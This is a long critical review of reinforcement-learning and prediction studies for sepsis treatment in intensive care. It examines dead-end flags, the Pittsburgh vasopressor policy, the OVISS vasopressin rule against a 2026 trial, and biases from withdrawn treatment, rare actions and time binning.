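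Giving a state a red flag is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it a dead-end. The flag also depends on the median value across the 25 possible treatments, which Fatemi and colleagues chose because the highest value may be an error. A state can get a red flag while 12 of the 25 treatments look safer than the threshold, whereas in a true dead-end every treatment fails. They warn against reading red flags as dead-ends in the mathematical sense.

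They used 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour windows. They kept a fifth of the patients for testing, including 282 who died. The table shows how many of the test patients' states had a flag at each point before the end of the record:

| Hours before the end | Died, red | Died, yellow | Survived, red | Survived, yellow |
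|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Red flags are very rare in survivors at any given moment, and flags become more common as death approaches. But 60% of the patients who died had no flag of either colour four hours before death. The rates may also be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients.

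A survivor has up to 18 windows in which to set off a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is higher per patient than per window. The study's analysis of first flags gives some idea of the rate per patient. Among patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it, 74 died and 77 survived, so a first flag was followed by recovery about as often as by death. Persistent flags are much more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for eight hours or longer, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

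Fatemi and colleagues also read the clinical notes of three patients who died, and take the notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist. All three patients' notes record decisions or discussions about limiting treatment or moving to comfort care. The study's definition of death includes patients whose life support doctors disconnected, so some of these "dead-ends" may reflect decisions to stop treatment. Such decisions are common. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 52% of the patients who died in intensive care. Many of those patients would have died anyway, but a record that ends this way cannot show that death was unavoidable.

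Researchers who predict death after a stroke face the same problem. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients* repeated its analysis without patients whose treatment had probably been withdrawn, and the results barely changed. The sepsis teams could check their high-risk flags the same way.

### Earlier warnings and more alarms

The distributional version by Killian and colleagues replaces each average value with the CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A small α makes the program more pessimistic, so it raises flags sooner. In the MIMIC-IV comparison described earlier, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79, against 0.66 for the original method. Warnings also came about 10 hours earlier on average. (The paper calls the 0.79 a mean over the settings of α in one place and a maximum in another. A maximum chosen on the test patients would be slightly too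 favourable.)

The distributional method also beat the original when trained on less data. With 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data, its area was about 0.70, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for the original. It reached 0.79 only with the full set, which the team had also used to tune the method's settings. That tuning may explain part of the jump.

The gain in warning time is harder to interpret, because a more pessimistic program also flags more people who survive. An appendix lists the share of patients who never received a flag, from which the false alarms follow:

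| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| Distributional, α = 1 (the plain average) | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| Distributional, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| Distributional, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

*The last column is calculated from the flag rates and the number of deaths among the test patients.*

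At α = 0.1, the program flags nine in ten of the patients who died, but also seven in ten of those who survived. A flagged patient has a 17% risk of death, compared with 13.5% for the test group as a whole, so a flag gives a doctor almost no information. The setting α = 1 looks more useful. It flags many more of the patients who died than the original method does, and its flags are about as reliable. Killian and colleagues want hospitals to choose α and the thresholds for themselves, which makes sense if staff can see what share of deaths and what share of survivors each setting flags.

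The 10-hour figure comes from comparing the two methods at fixed thresholds, where their false-alarm rates differ. Flagging every patient on arrival would give the longest warning, so a fairer comparison would set both methods to flag the same share of survivors and then measure the warning time.

Whether a flag on a survivor is an error depends on what the flag means. If it marks a dead-end, a state from which no patient recovers, every flag on a survivor is wrong. If it means that the patient was in danger, some of these flags may have been correct, and the patients survived because they were treated. We cannot tell from the records which survivors were saved by treatment and which were never in much danger. An independent clinician who read the chart up to the moment of the flag could at least judge whether the flag was reasonable.

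Neither team reports such a review. Fatemi and colleagues list the lack of clinician review and of data from a second hospital among their limitations. In 2023 Killian and colleagues wrote that they were working with clinicians to apply their method to real healthcare problems, but no published results appear to have followed.

### Would a simple severity score have found the same patients?

Doctors could predict death in intensive care long before reinforcement learning, using models such as the Simplified Acute Physiology Score II (SAPS II), which uses 17 measurements. *Identification of high-risk subgroups in very elderly intensive care unit patients* (2007) found that such models could reliably identify very elderly patients at very high risk. Up to almost 10% of patients had a risk of death above 80%. A decision tree with only a few measurements did about as well overall as SAPS II.

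SOFA is a natural baseline because the models already receive it as an input. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier, the original SOFA score alone had an area under the curve of 0.732 among sepsis patients on vasopressors or similar drugs, higher than the 0.66 of the original dead-end method but lower than the 0.79 of the distributional one. The patients and the definitions of death differ, so these figures do not settle which is better, but they show that the comparison is worth making. An easy test would be to flag patients once their SOFA score passes a threshold, then count deaths and false alarms in the same test group, but none of the three studies reports this. Fatemi and colleagues plot SOFA beside their values and argue that the values fall more sharply and vary less, but they give no detection rate for SOFA.

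In the Pittsburgh program, SOFA is both an input and part of the reward, so the finding that low-valued states have high SOFA scores is less impressive. The reward for a falling score slightly favours patients with high scores, since a survivor who goes from 12 to 2 gains 1.25 and one who goes from 4 to 2 gains only 0.25. Over a long stay, however, the hourly penalty for an unchanged score outweighs this advantage. If patients with high scores tend to stay longer, they will have lower values even if all of them survive. Some of the agreement between value and SOFA may therefore come from the design of the reward.

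*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) raises a similar issue because its reward includes factors linked to mortality and indicators from treatment guidelines. These may help a program learn, but if its policy then follows the guidelines, the agreement is partly a result of the reward's design.

The programs can also infer danger from how doctors respond to it. The SOFA score includes the vasopressor dose, and the dead-end networks receive the previous treatment as part of the state. In the first-flag analysis by Fatemi and colleagues, the values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors were sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors. (The paper's introduction says that the values reveal deterioration four to eight hours ahead of clinical interventions, which is hard to reconcile with this timing.) If the doctors had already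 increased treatment by the time the flag appeared, the flag may have added little to what they knew.

### Choosing the model that agrees with clinicians

Another weakness of the agreement with clinical knowledge is that the Pittsburgh researchers used it to choose their model. They stopped training after two passes and weighted the sampling towards deaths, noting in each case that the results then agreed better with clinical knowledge.

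Both choices are defensible. In ordinary prediction, researchers stop training when accuracy on new patients starts to fall. Offline reinforcement learning has no such measure, because nobody knows the true value of a treatment. The network trained for seven passes greatly overestimated a dying patient's prospects, and clinical knowledge is a good reason to reject that network.

But if researchers select a model because it agrees with clinical knowledge, that agreement is no longer independent evidence. If ten versions of a network rank patients differently and the team keeps the one that ranks them as doctors would, that version will match clinical knowledge even if the method doesn't tend to produce such models. The patient in the seven-pass example also came from the validation group, whose distributions the study presents as evidence.

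Nanayakkara and colleagues reply that their finding about vasopressors for dying patients held at every length of training they tried. It also held without the extra weighting, with a second distributional algorithm, and when they combined networks in different ways. This is a good answer for the vasopressor finding but does not cover the claim about risk. The seven-pass network is a counterexample to that claim, since its values failed to show the danger in a dying patient. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not report whether the two peaks 48 hours before death also appear without the weighting.

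A better test would separate choosing the model's settings from evaluating the model. Before training, doctors could write down how the risk should change in particular situations, for example when lactate rises while blood pressure is stable. The researchers could then choose the training length and weighting on one group of patients, and have other doctors judge the final model on a second group.

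### Predicting a death and preventing it

Suppose Patient E has a 90% risk of death whatever the doctors do, while Patient F has a 40% risk under the current treatment and would have a 20% risk under a different one. A program that predicts death well should rank E first, but changing the treatment would lower only F's risk. Doctors can't tell this from the predicted risks of 90% and 40%. They would need to compare the same patient's risk under both treatments, and each record contains only the treatment the patient received.

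The 2022 editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* points out that knowing a patient is at risk of death does not tell a doctor how to reduce the risk. It presents reinforcement learning as the answer because this method assigns a value to every treatment. But a program that learns from records estimates these values by comparing patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. As the World 2 example showed, unrecorded differences between these patients can make a drug's estimated value badly wrong, even when the program predicts death accurately.

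Dead-end discovery shows how different the two tasks are. A perfect dead-end alarm would go off only when nothing could help any more, so it might spare a patient futile treatment but could not save anyone. Fatemi and colleagues note that the states just before a dead-end matter most, because they may offer the last chance to act. Finding these states again requires comparing treatments to distinguish those that lead into the dead-end from those that lead away from it.

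Fatemi and colleagues found that the treatments patients received around the first flag had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 options, and concluded that better treatments were available. But even if all 25 treatments were equally good and their estimates differed only by random error, the fifth-highest estimate would lie about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. The gap also appears in patients who recovered.

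They also argue that survivors and non-survivors had similar values and SOFA scores before the flag, so the groups were not inherently different and treatment may have made the difference. This is weak evidence, since patients with the same SOFA score can have different infections or chronic illnesses. Killian and colleagues are more cautious about the distributional version and make no causal claims about how treatments affect outcomes.

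Nanayakkara and colleagues also infer cause from prediction in one passage of the Pittsburgh study. For patients who died, the death peak was larger under "no treatment" than under any other option, and they write that going without treatment for even one hour can be fatal in these states. That may be true, since untreated shock kills quickly. But the program would learn the same pattern if many of the patients left untreated in their last hours were those whose families and doctors had already decided to stop treatment, and the training data do not identify those patients.

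## Why does the learned policy give vasopressors to dying patients more often than clinicians did?

The Pittsburgh program's recommendations differed most clearly from the treatment doctors had recorded when patients were about to die. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the program consistently recommended vasopressors in these patients' last hours, and more often as death approached. Doctors had given vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. However, the program recommended fluids to patients who died about as often as doctors had given them.

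Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families sometimes decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop life-prolonging treatment, and that the training data did not record these decisions. They write that the difference between the policy and the clinicians "does not imply that physicians are systematically acting sub-optimally". Their suggestion that more frequent vasopressors might help can only apply to patients whose doctors were still trying to save them.

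The 40% figure is also lower than the overall rate at which doctors treat such patients, because it covers only those who died. If half of 200 patients in the same state get a vasopressor, and the drug cuts the risk of death from 60% to 30%, then 60 untreated and 30 treated patients die. Only a third of those who died had received the drug, although doctors gave it to half of all the patients. Doctors didn't know who would die, so a fairer comparison would include everyone who passed through the same state, including survivors.

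### What the robustness checks rule out

Nanayakkara and colleagues checked whether their choice of method had produced the disagreement. They made four changes:

- They trained networks without the weighting that made deaths more frequent in the training batches.
- They replaced C51 with a quantile algorithm, which has no fixed range of returns.
- They let the bootstrapped networks vote, and gave a vasopressor only if at least a set percentage of them favoured one.
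- They averaged the networks' expected values, giving more weight to networks trained on more patients.

The results were similar each time, and the pattern also appeared in validation patients. This is good evidence that the preference for vasopressors does not come from one badly trained network, the oversampling of deaths or the limits of C51. The majority vote is especially useful because it would remove a preference found in only a few networks.

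But every version learned from the same hospital's records with the same rewards. The validation patients came from that hospital too, so their families and doctors made the same kinds of decisions. If something unrecorded makes untreated patients look worse off, all the networks will learn the same mistake, and their combined vote will repeat it.

### Five possible explanations

| Explanation | What else should be true |
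|---|---|
| Doctors undertreated these patients | The gap remains among patients who wanted full treatment, and more vasopressor lowers their mortality in a trial |
| Doctors and families had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment | The gap is widest in the last hours and shrinks when researchers leave these patients out |
| Doctors gave the drug to patients who were sicker than the records show | The drug looks worse than it is, so the program recommends it too rarely |
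| The records contain too few similar patients | Networks trained on different patients disagree about the drug |
| The reward ignores what patients want | The program recommends the drug whenever it slightly raises the chance of survival, even to patients who have refused it |

Undertreatment could explain the overall gap, but not the sharp fall in vasopressor use in the last ten hours. A doctor trying to save a patient with falling blood pressure would normally start a vasopressor or raise the dose. A decision to stop treatment explains the fall much better, and such decisions are common. They were involved in 52% of intensive-care deaths in the French data. When discussing how to evaluate policies, Nanayakkara and colleagues write that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critical patients unless the family has decided to end it. If so, many of the untreated hours near death come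 from patients whose families had made that decision.

The 40% average for the whole period before death is harder to interpret, because some of these patients may not have been in shock until near the end and would not have needed a vasopressor before then.

Confounding by severity cannot explain why the program recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, because this bias would make it recommend them less often. In the World 2 example, doctors gave the drug mostly to sicker patients, so a drug that saved lives looked harmful. The dose of a vasopressor can also be a strong marker of severity. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes a study of vasopressin, a second drug for septic shock. Patients who were on 28 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they started vasopressin had nearly twice the odds of death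 of those on 9. At 72 micrograms, the odds were nearly four times as high. Sicker patients need more norepinephrine, so these figures do not show that the dose killed them, but a program with incomplete information about severity could learn that it did.

The two biases may matter at different times. Early in a stay, doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, which makes the drugs look harmful. Near the end, they stop giving them to patients who are certain to die, which makes the drugs look helpful. Even if vasopressors had no effect on survival, a program trained on these decisions could learn to use them sparingly at first and almost always near death.

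### How withdrawn treatment can make a useless drug look life-saving

In an invented example, 150 patients have identical measurements in the records. Of these, 100 want full treatment, and half of them die whether or not they get a vasopressor. The other 50 have moved to comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. They get no vasopressor, and all die.

| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
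|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 60 patients, 30 die (50%) | 40 patients, 20 die (50%) |
| Comfort care | none | 50 patients, 50 die (100%) |
| What the program sees | 60 patients, 30 die (50%) | 90 patients, 70 die (78%) |

The drug does nothing, yet patients who got it appear to have a 50% risk of death, compared with 78% for those who didn't. With the Pittsburgh rewards of 15 and −15, and ignoring the smaller terms, giving the vasopressor has a value of 0 and withholding it has a value of −8.3. A program that maximises value would give the drug to all 150 patients, while the doctors gave it to 40%. A drug that raised the risk of death from 50% to 60% would still look better than no drug.

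The error would be larger if doctors had treated the other patients better. If they had given the vasopressor to 90 of the 100 patients who wanted full treatment, the death rate without it would appear to be 92%, because nearly everyone left untreated would be in comfort care. The records contain many examples of dying patients both on and off vasopressors, because doctors gave them the drug in some hours and not in others. But the records probably contain few patients with very low blood pressure who wanted full treatment and did not get the drug, and the program would need those patients for a fair comparison.

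The example treats the choice as a single decision, but the Pittsburgh program decides every hour. Its value for leaving a patient untreated this hour assumes the best treatment from the next hour on, so if clinicians withdraw vasopressors eight hours before death, the death counts only partly against the first untreated hour. In the final hour, the record links "no vasopressor" directly to a reward of −15. The bias should therefore grow as death approaches, and the program's preference for vasopressors does grow over that period. A real benefit in the sickest patients would produce the same trend, so the trend alone cannot distinguish bias from benefit.

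Some of these decisions also show up indirectly in the network's inputs, which include the circulation part of the SOFA score. That score covers the previous 24 hours, so a patient whose doctors stopped norepinephrine this morning can still have 3 or 4 points this afternoon. If the patient's blood pressure is now normal, the doctors probably stopped the drug because the patient had improved, but if it is very low, they may well have moved to comfort care. The network can learn that patients with a high circulation score, low blood pressure and no vasopressor usually die, even though none of its inputs records why the drug was stopped.

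Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward, which depends on whether the patient lives and not on what the family decided. This is a real problem, but it is separate from the bias in the table. Suppose the program knew the drug's true effect, and a vasopressor raised a dying patient's chance of survival from 1% to 2%. That gain would outweigh the SOFA penalty, so the program would recommend the drug. It would also recommend it for a patient who had refused further treatment, because the reward doesn't account for refusal, discomfort or how a person wants to die.

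The two problems need different remedies. Leaving comfort-care patients out of the training data could correct the drug's estimated value, but the program would still recommend it to people who had refused it. Clinicians could prevent this by entering each patient's wishes at the bedside, though that alone would not correct the values the program uses for everyone else. Researchers could look for treatment limits in the clinical notes, where Fatemi and colleagues found signs of them for three patients who died.

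### Did the doctors ignore low blood pressure?

The program recommends vasopressors much more often as mean pressure falls, which is sensible because raising the pressure is a main purpose of these drugs. It also recommends them much more often as SV × R (stroke volume times resistance) falls, but this adds little to the first finding, because in the circulation model SV × R is mean pressure divided by heart rate, times a constant.

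Nanayakkara and colleagues report that clinicians, by contrast, did not clearly give vasopressors more often at lower blood pressures, but did give them more often to patients with higher SOFA scores. They suggest that these differences could point to better treatment strategies.

A simpler reason why doctors' use of the drug might not follow blood pressure is that the drug raises it. For example, a patient's MAP falls to 55, the doctor starts norepinephrine, the MAP rises to 68, and the infusion continues for two days. The record now contains about 48 hours with a vasopressor and an acceptable pressure, and perhaps one hour with a low pressure and no vasopressor. The doctor responded to low pressure as the guidelines suggest, but in the hourly data the drug is associated with normal pressure. Patients in comfort care strengthen this misleading association, because many have low pressure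 and no vasopressor.

To see what doctors respond to, researchers could count how often doctors start a vasopressor at each blood pressure, using only hours when the patient wants full treatment and is not yet on a vasopressor. They could then fairly compare these rates with the learned policy's recommendations for the same hours.

Vasopressor use also rises with SOFA partly because the score counts the vasopressor dose, which would happen even if no doctor looked at the score. Doctors may well give more vasopressors to patients whose other organs are failing, but showing this would require a comparison that leaves out the score's circulation points.

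### What trials say about giving vasopressors earlier

For some of these patients, the program's advice matches standard care. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis guidelines already suggest a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low after fluids. If a patient with a MAP of 50 wants full treatment but is not receiving a vasopressor, a doctor would see the problem without the program. The advice would be new only if it meant starting vasopressors earlier than doctors do now, or giving more to patients whose pressure is already adequate.

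Trials give little reason to expect a large benefit from starting vasopressors earlier. In the recent ARISE FLUIDS trial, St Emlyn's reports in *To squeeze or not to squeeze*, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock in the emergency department to one of two strategies for 6 to 24 hours. One group received restricted fluids and early vasopressors, and the other received more fluid and later vasopressors. The main outcome was the number of days each patient spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90.

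A specialist commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal reports that mortality at 28 and 90 days was higher in the early-vasopressor group, though not significantly. The specialist adds that more than 1,000 eligible patients never entered the trial, which makes it harder to know who the result applies to. The trial also changed fluids and vasopressors together, so it cannot show the effect of the vasopressor alone.

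Giving more vasopressor to reach a higher blood pressure is not clearly better either. The 65 Trial, described in Critical Care Reviews' *65 trial*, tested giving less vasopressor to older intensive-care patients whose blood vessels had widened. Its researchers worried that doctors routinely overshot the target of 65 mmHg and needlessly exposed patients to heart and circulatory harm. A commentary summarised on an NHS page about the trial concludes that a target of 60 to 65 mmHg seems more than adequate for most of these patients, but warns against letting the pressure fall so low that the organs get too little blood.

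Neither trial selected patients in their last hours, so they don't directly test the Pittsburgh recommendation. But trials of similar ideas have not found a clear survival benefit, so a program that learns "more vasopressor, sooner" from records needs strong evidence to support that advice.

### Vasopressin as a second drug

Researchers have separately studied when to add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels through different receptors from norepinephrine. Doctors usually add it at a low fixed dose when norepinephrine is not enough. The Pittsburgh program cannot be used to study this question because it converts every vasopressor into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. The vasopressin research cannot settle the disagreement about dying patients. But unlike the Pittsburgh study, it includes a randomised trial of nearly the same question that researchers had studied with reinforcement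 learning.

The guidelines leave room for disagreement about when to add vasopressin. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read studies of artificial intelligence, they suggest adding it when norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, and note that some doctors do so at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. This range reflects practice more than trial evidence.

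One large trial, VASST, compared low-dose vasopressin with additional norepinephrine in 778 patients and found no survival benefit overall. The review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the norepinephrine group. Vasopressin could work best early, but the result could also be chance, since the test for whether its effect differed between milder and more severe shock gave a p-value of 0.10.

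Hospital records are a poor guide to the timing because patients who start at different points differ in how sick they are. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) compared patients whose doctors did and did not follow a local rule to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the rule and 52.6% when they did not.

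But a patient who never needed that much norepinephrine, and so never got vasopressin, counts as treated according to the rule. The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the lower-mortality group were in this category. A mortality gap remained after adjustment for SOFA, drug doses and other measures of illness, but de Nadal warns that confounding and bias from the timing of treatment could still explain it.

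### The OVISS program and the 2026 trial

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used reinforcement learning to find a better rule for when to start vasopressin. The researchers trained a program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals who had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine. For each hour, up to 120 hours after shock began, the program chose whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then compared its choices with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients in three other datasets.

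The program would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors' decisions matched the program's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Part of the preference for vasopressin may come from the reward, which combined hospital mortality with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so it can improve the reward without improving survival. It may also lower the SOFA score, since the original circulation points count norepinephrine but not vasopressin. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team weighted every part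 of the reward equally, or when they lengthened the time between decisions from one hour to two.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value of 1.46 for the lower mortality. This means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46. A decision to stop life support can easily be linked to death that strongly, since it doubled the risk in the invented example. It also makes a doctor unlikely to start a new vasopressor. The main text of the OVISS article does not mention such decisions.

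In one further test, as expected, following the program's rule did not predict death in odd rather than even hours, but withdrawn treatment would not have produced such a pattern either. A second test is more reassuring. If untreated patients died mainly because doctors had withdrawn care, starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began might have been associated with lower mortality. It was not, although confounding by severity could have hidden that effect by making patients on vasopressin look worse.

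Some readers took the association as proof of benefit. A clinician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* said the study shows that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier. Kalimouttou and colleagues made a weaker claim and called for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that a randomised trial published in *JAMA* had found no improvement in mortality or other outcomes when vasopressin was started earlier. The trial's research question and the article's Salt Lake City dateline match VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), each hospital alternated monthly between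 a low and a high norepinephrine threshold for starting vasopressin, with the starting threshold chosen at random. Doctors could depart from the threshold when they thought a patient needed something else.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Comparison of past decisions with a learned rule | Randomised by hospital and month |
| Patients | 10,217 in the external records | 2,050 planned |
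| Norepinephrine dose for an earlier start | Median 0.20 under the learned rule | Threshold of 0.1 |
| Norepinephrine dose for a later start | Median 0.37 under doctors' decisions | Threshold of 0.4 |
| Mortality | Lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule | No improvement with an earlier start |

*Doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The mortality result is that of the 2026 trial, which appears to be VASSPR.*

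One of the trial's two thresholds is below the OVISS doses and the other is above them, so the trial compared a wider difference in timing. A program that treats 87% of patients implies that starting earlier helps most of them. If so, the lower threshold should have led to better outcomes. Randomisation also accounts for withdrawn treatment, because patients whose families will later choose comfort care are about equally likely to be in either group.

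The VASSPR result does not refute the OVISS rule. VASSPR used the same threshold for everyone, while the OVISS rule also used lactate, SOFA and the time since shock began. The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. The OVISS odds ratio would give a smaller fall, from 33.0% to 28.5%, which a trial of the planned size would detect only about two times in three.

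Earlier trials also make a large benefit unlikely. *ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 with vasopressin and similar drugs, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The OVISS result corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88 at the mortality in its external records, which is near the most favourable end of that interval. The guide called for caution about OVISS for this reason.

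A similar trial of the Pittsburgh recommendation would be harder to design. Doctors could not ethically withhold all vasopressors from patients with septic shock and very low blood pressure just to test the program's recommendation. They could compare earlier with later norepinephrine, or a higher with a lower pressure target, among patients who want full treatment. Such a trial could show whether giving vasopressors more often, as the program recommends, helps patients, but not whether an hour without treatment is as dangerous as the program's values suggest.

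## What errors arise when a policy is learned from past records?

Even if the records noted every family's decision to stop treatment, a program could still learn a bad policy from them. Some errors come from the learning method, which tends to overrate treatments that few patients received. Others arise earlier, when researchers turn hospital charts into rows of data and decide which patients to include.

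### Overrating rare treatments

Suppose patients in a certain state have a 70% chance of surviving whichever treatment they receive. If the reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, every treatment has a value of 6. Doctors nearly always chose one of a few common treatments, but the records also contain five unusual ones, each given to four patients. There is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four patients on a given unusual treatment survived, and a 75% chance that this happened for at least one of the five. If it did, a program that estimates values from these records alone would give that treatment a value of 15, and the maximum in the Bellman equation would select it.

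The mistake spreads to earlier hours, because the program uses the maximum as the value of the whole state. If each maximum is too high by b, the excess after n decisions is

b · (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

A b of 0.05 corresponds to a sixth of a percentage point of mortality. With that b and the Pittsburgh discount factor of 0.999, the excess reaches about 2.3 after 48 hourly decisions, which corresponds to nearly eight percentage points.

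When no patient in a state received a treatment, the network has to estimate that treatment's value from patients in other states. For example, doctors would hardly ever give a high vasopressor dose to a patient whose mean pressure is already 90. The network bases its estimate for that dose on patients with much lower pressures, and there are no records to correct it. Researchers call this *extrapolation error*. Yan and colleagues warn that generalising beyond clinical expertise in this way can produce harmful recommendations.

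One remedy is to leave rare treatments out of the maximum. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, did this with batch-constrained Q-learning. They first estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in each state. During training, they excluded any treatment from the next state's maximum if its probability fell below a threshold. In the example above, a suitable threshold would exclude all five unusual treatments, so their lucky results could not affect the maximum.

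The Pittsburgh paper describes no such filter. Its program takes the maximum over all nine treatments during training and factors in clinicians' habits only afterwards, in the preference score. A low β can then stop the program from recommending a rare treatment, but the treatment's inflated value may already have raised the values of earlier states.

### Nine actions instead of 25

Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the policy fewer treatments to choose from. If the five unusual treatments in the example were merged into one, 20 patients would have received it, and the chance that all 20 survived would be less than one in 1,000.

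If all treatments are equally good and their estimates have independent random errors of the same size, the highest of 25 estimates is on average 1.97 standard deviations too high, and the highest of nine is 1.49 too high. With nine treatments instead of 25, each also has about 2.8 times as many patients, which shrinks the errors by 40%. Together, these effects cut the overestimate by more than half. The real reduction is probably smaller for some states, because doctors choose some treatments much more often than others, so some of the nine will still be rare.

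The hourly time step gives the error more chances to accumulate. The Pittsburgh program takes 48 maximums in two days, while a program that decides every four hours takes 12. If each decision added the same excess of 0.05, the total would be about 2.3 for the Pittsburgh program and 0.6 for the other. But the excess per decision depends on the data and may differ between the two, so we can't tell from these figures alone which design has the larger error.

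Merging treatments also makes each recommendation less specific. Patients on 0.16 and 0.6 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute both fall in the top Pittsburgh band, but they are two levels apart in Sun and Tang's 25-action grid. The band's value reflects the mix of doses doctors chose for similar patients, and a doctor who followed the recommendation might pick a very different dose.

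Confounding by severity can bias values in the opposite direction, and neither a filter nor a smaller set of actions addresses it. Liu and colleagues found that it had biased their learned policies against aggressive treatment, and report a training method that reduces this bias.

### When the state contains the effect of the treatment

Hospital staff record blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses at irregular times, so researchers have to summarise them for each four-hour or one-hour window. The obvious method pairs the average vital signs in a window with the treatment given in that window, which means some of the vital signs were measured after the treatment started.

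*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) describes look-ahead bias, in which the program learns from a state that already includes part of the treatment's effect. A doctor could not have known that effect when making the decision.

An invented patient, G, has a mean pressure that averages 70 during the morning and drops to 54 at noon. At 12:30 the doctor starts norepinephrine. The pressure is 68 at one o'clock, 70 at two and 72 at three, and it averages 71 over the following four hours. The average for the window from noon to four is (54 + 68 + 70 + 72)/4 = 66.

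| How the data describe the treatment | Pressure before | Pressure after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 70 | +16 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 66 | 71 | +5 |
| State from the window before the treatment | 70 | 66 | −4 |

When the state and treatment are taken from the same time window, the recorded state already includes most of the drug's effect. The record then appears to show that a doctor gave norepinephrine at an acceptable blood pressure of 66 and that it helped little.

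This can make a helpful drug look useless for the patients who need it. Suppose Patient H also has a pressure of 54 at noon and gets norepinephrine, but stays at 54 all afternoon and later dies, while Patient G survives. The data now link norepinephrine with survival at a pressure of 66 and with death at 54. When a doctor consults the program about an untreated patient with a pressure of 54, the value for norepinephrine comes from patients like H, even though the new patient might just as well respond like G.

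Researchers usually fix this by pairing each state with the treatment from the next window, as Sun and Tang did. The program then learns only from information that was available before the decision, which a doctor can also supply at the bedside.

The last row of the table shows an error that can remain after the fix. Patient G's blood pressure fell at noon and the doctor gave norepinephrine half an hour later, so both events are in the same window. The state now contains the normal pressure from the morning, so the drop appears to follow the norepinephrine, as if the drug had lowered the pressure, when the doctor gave it to raise the pressure.

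Frost and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur in MIMIC-IV intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for glucose readings that were followed by a change in the insulin rate. When both events fell within the same window, binning reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of pairs. The share was already high with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of very high or low glucose and combined separate insulin decisions into one.

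The fix is still worth making because old information is better than information from the future. But it makes drugs that doctors give in emergencies look worse than they are, since the emergency seems to come after the drug. Shorter windows reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Is the Pittsburgh program affected?

The Pittsburgh paper does not make clear whether its data contain the timing error. Nanayakkara and colleagues used the total fluid and the highest vasopressor rate given in each hour. If the vital signs come from the same hour, some will reflect the treatment. Treatment has less time to affect them in a one-hour window than in a four-hour one, but norepinephrine acts within minutes.

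The circulation model raises a second doubt. In the published formula, its network estimates the circulation at time *t* from readings up to and including *t* and from the treatment at *t*, but elsewhere the paper describes the treatment input as *previous* treatment. There is no problem if "treatment at *t*" means the dose given just before the reading, but if it means the dose the program is about to choose, the state already includes the dose that the program is supposed to decide.

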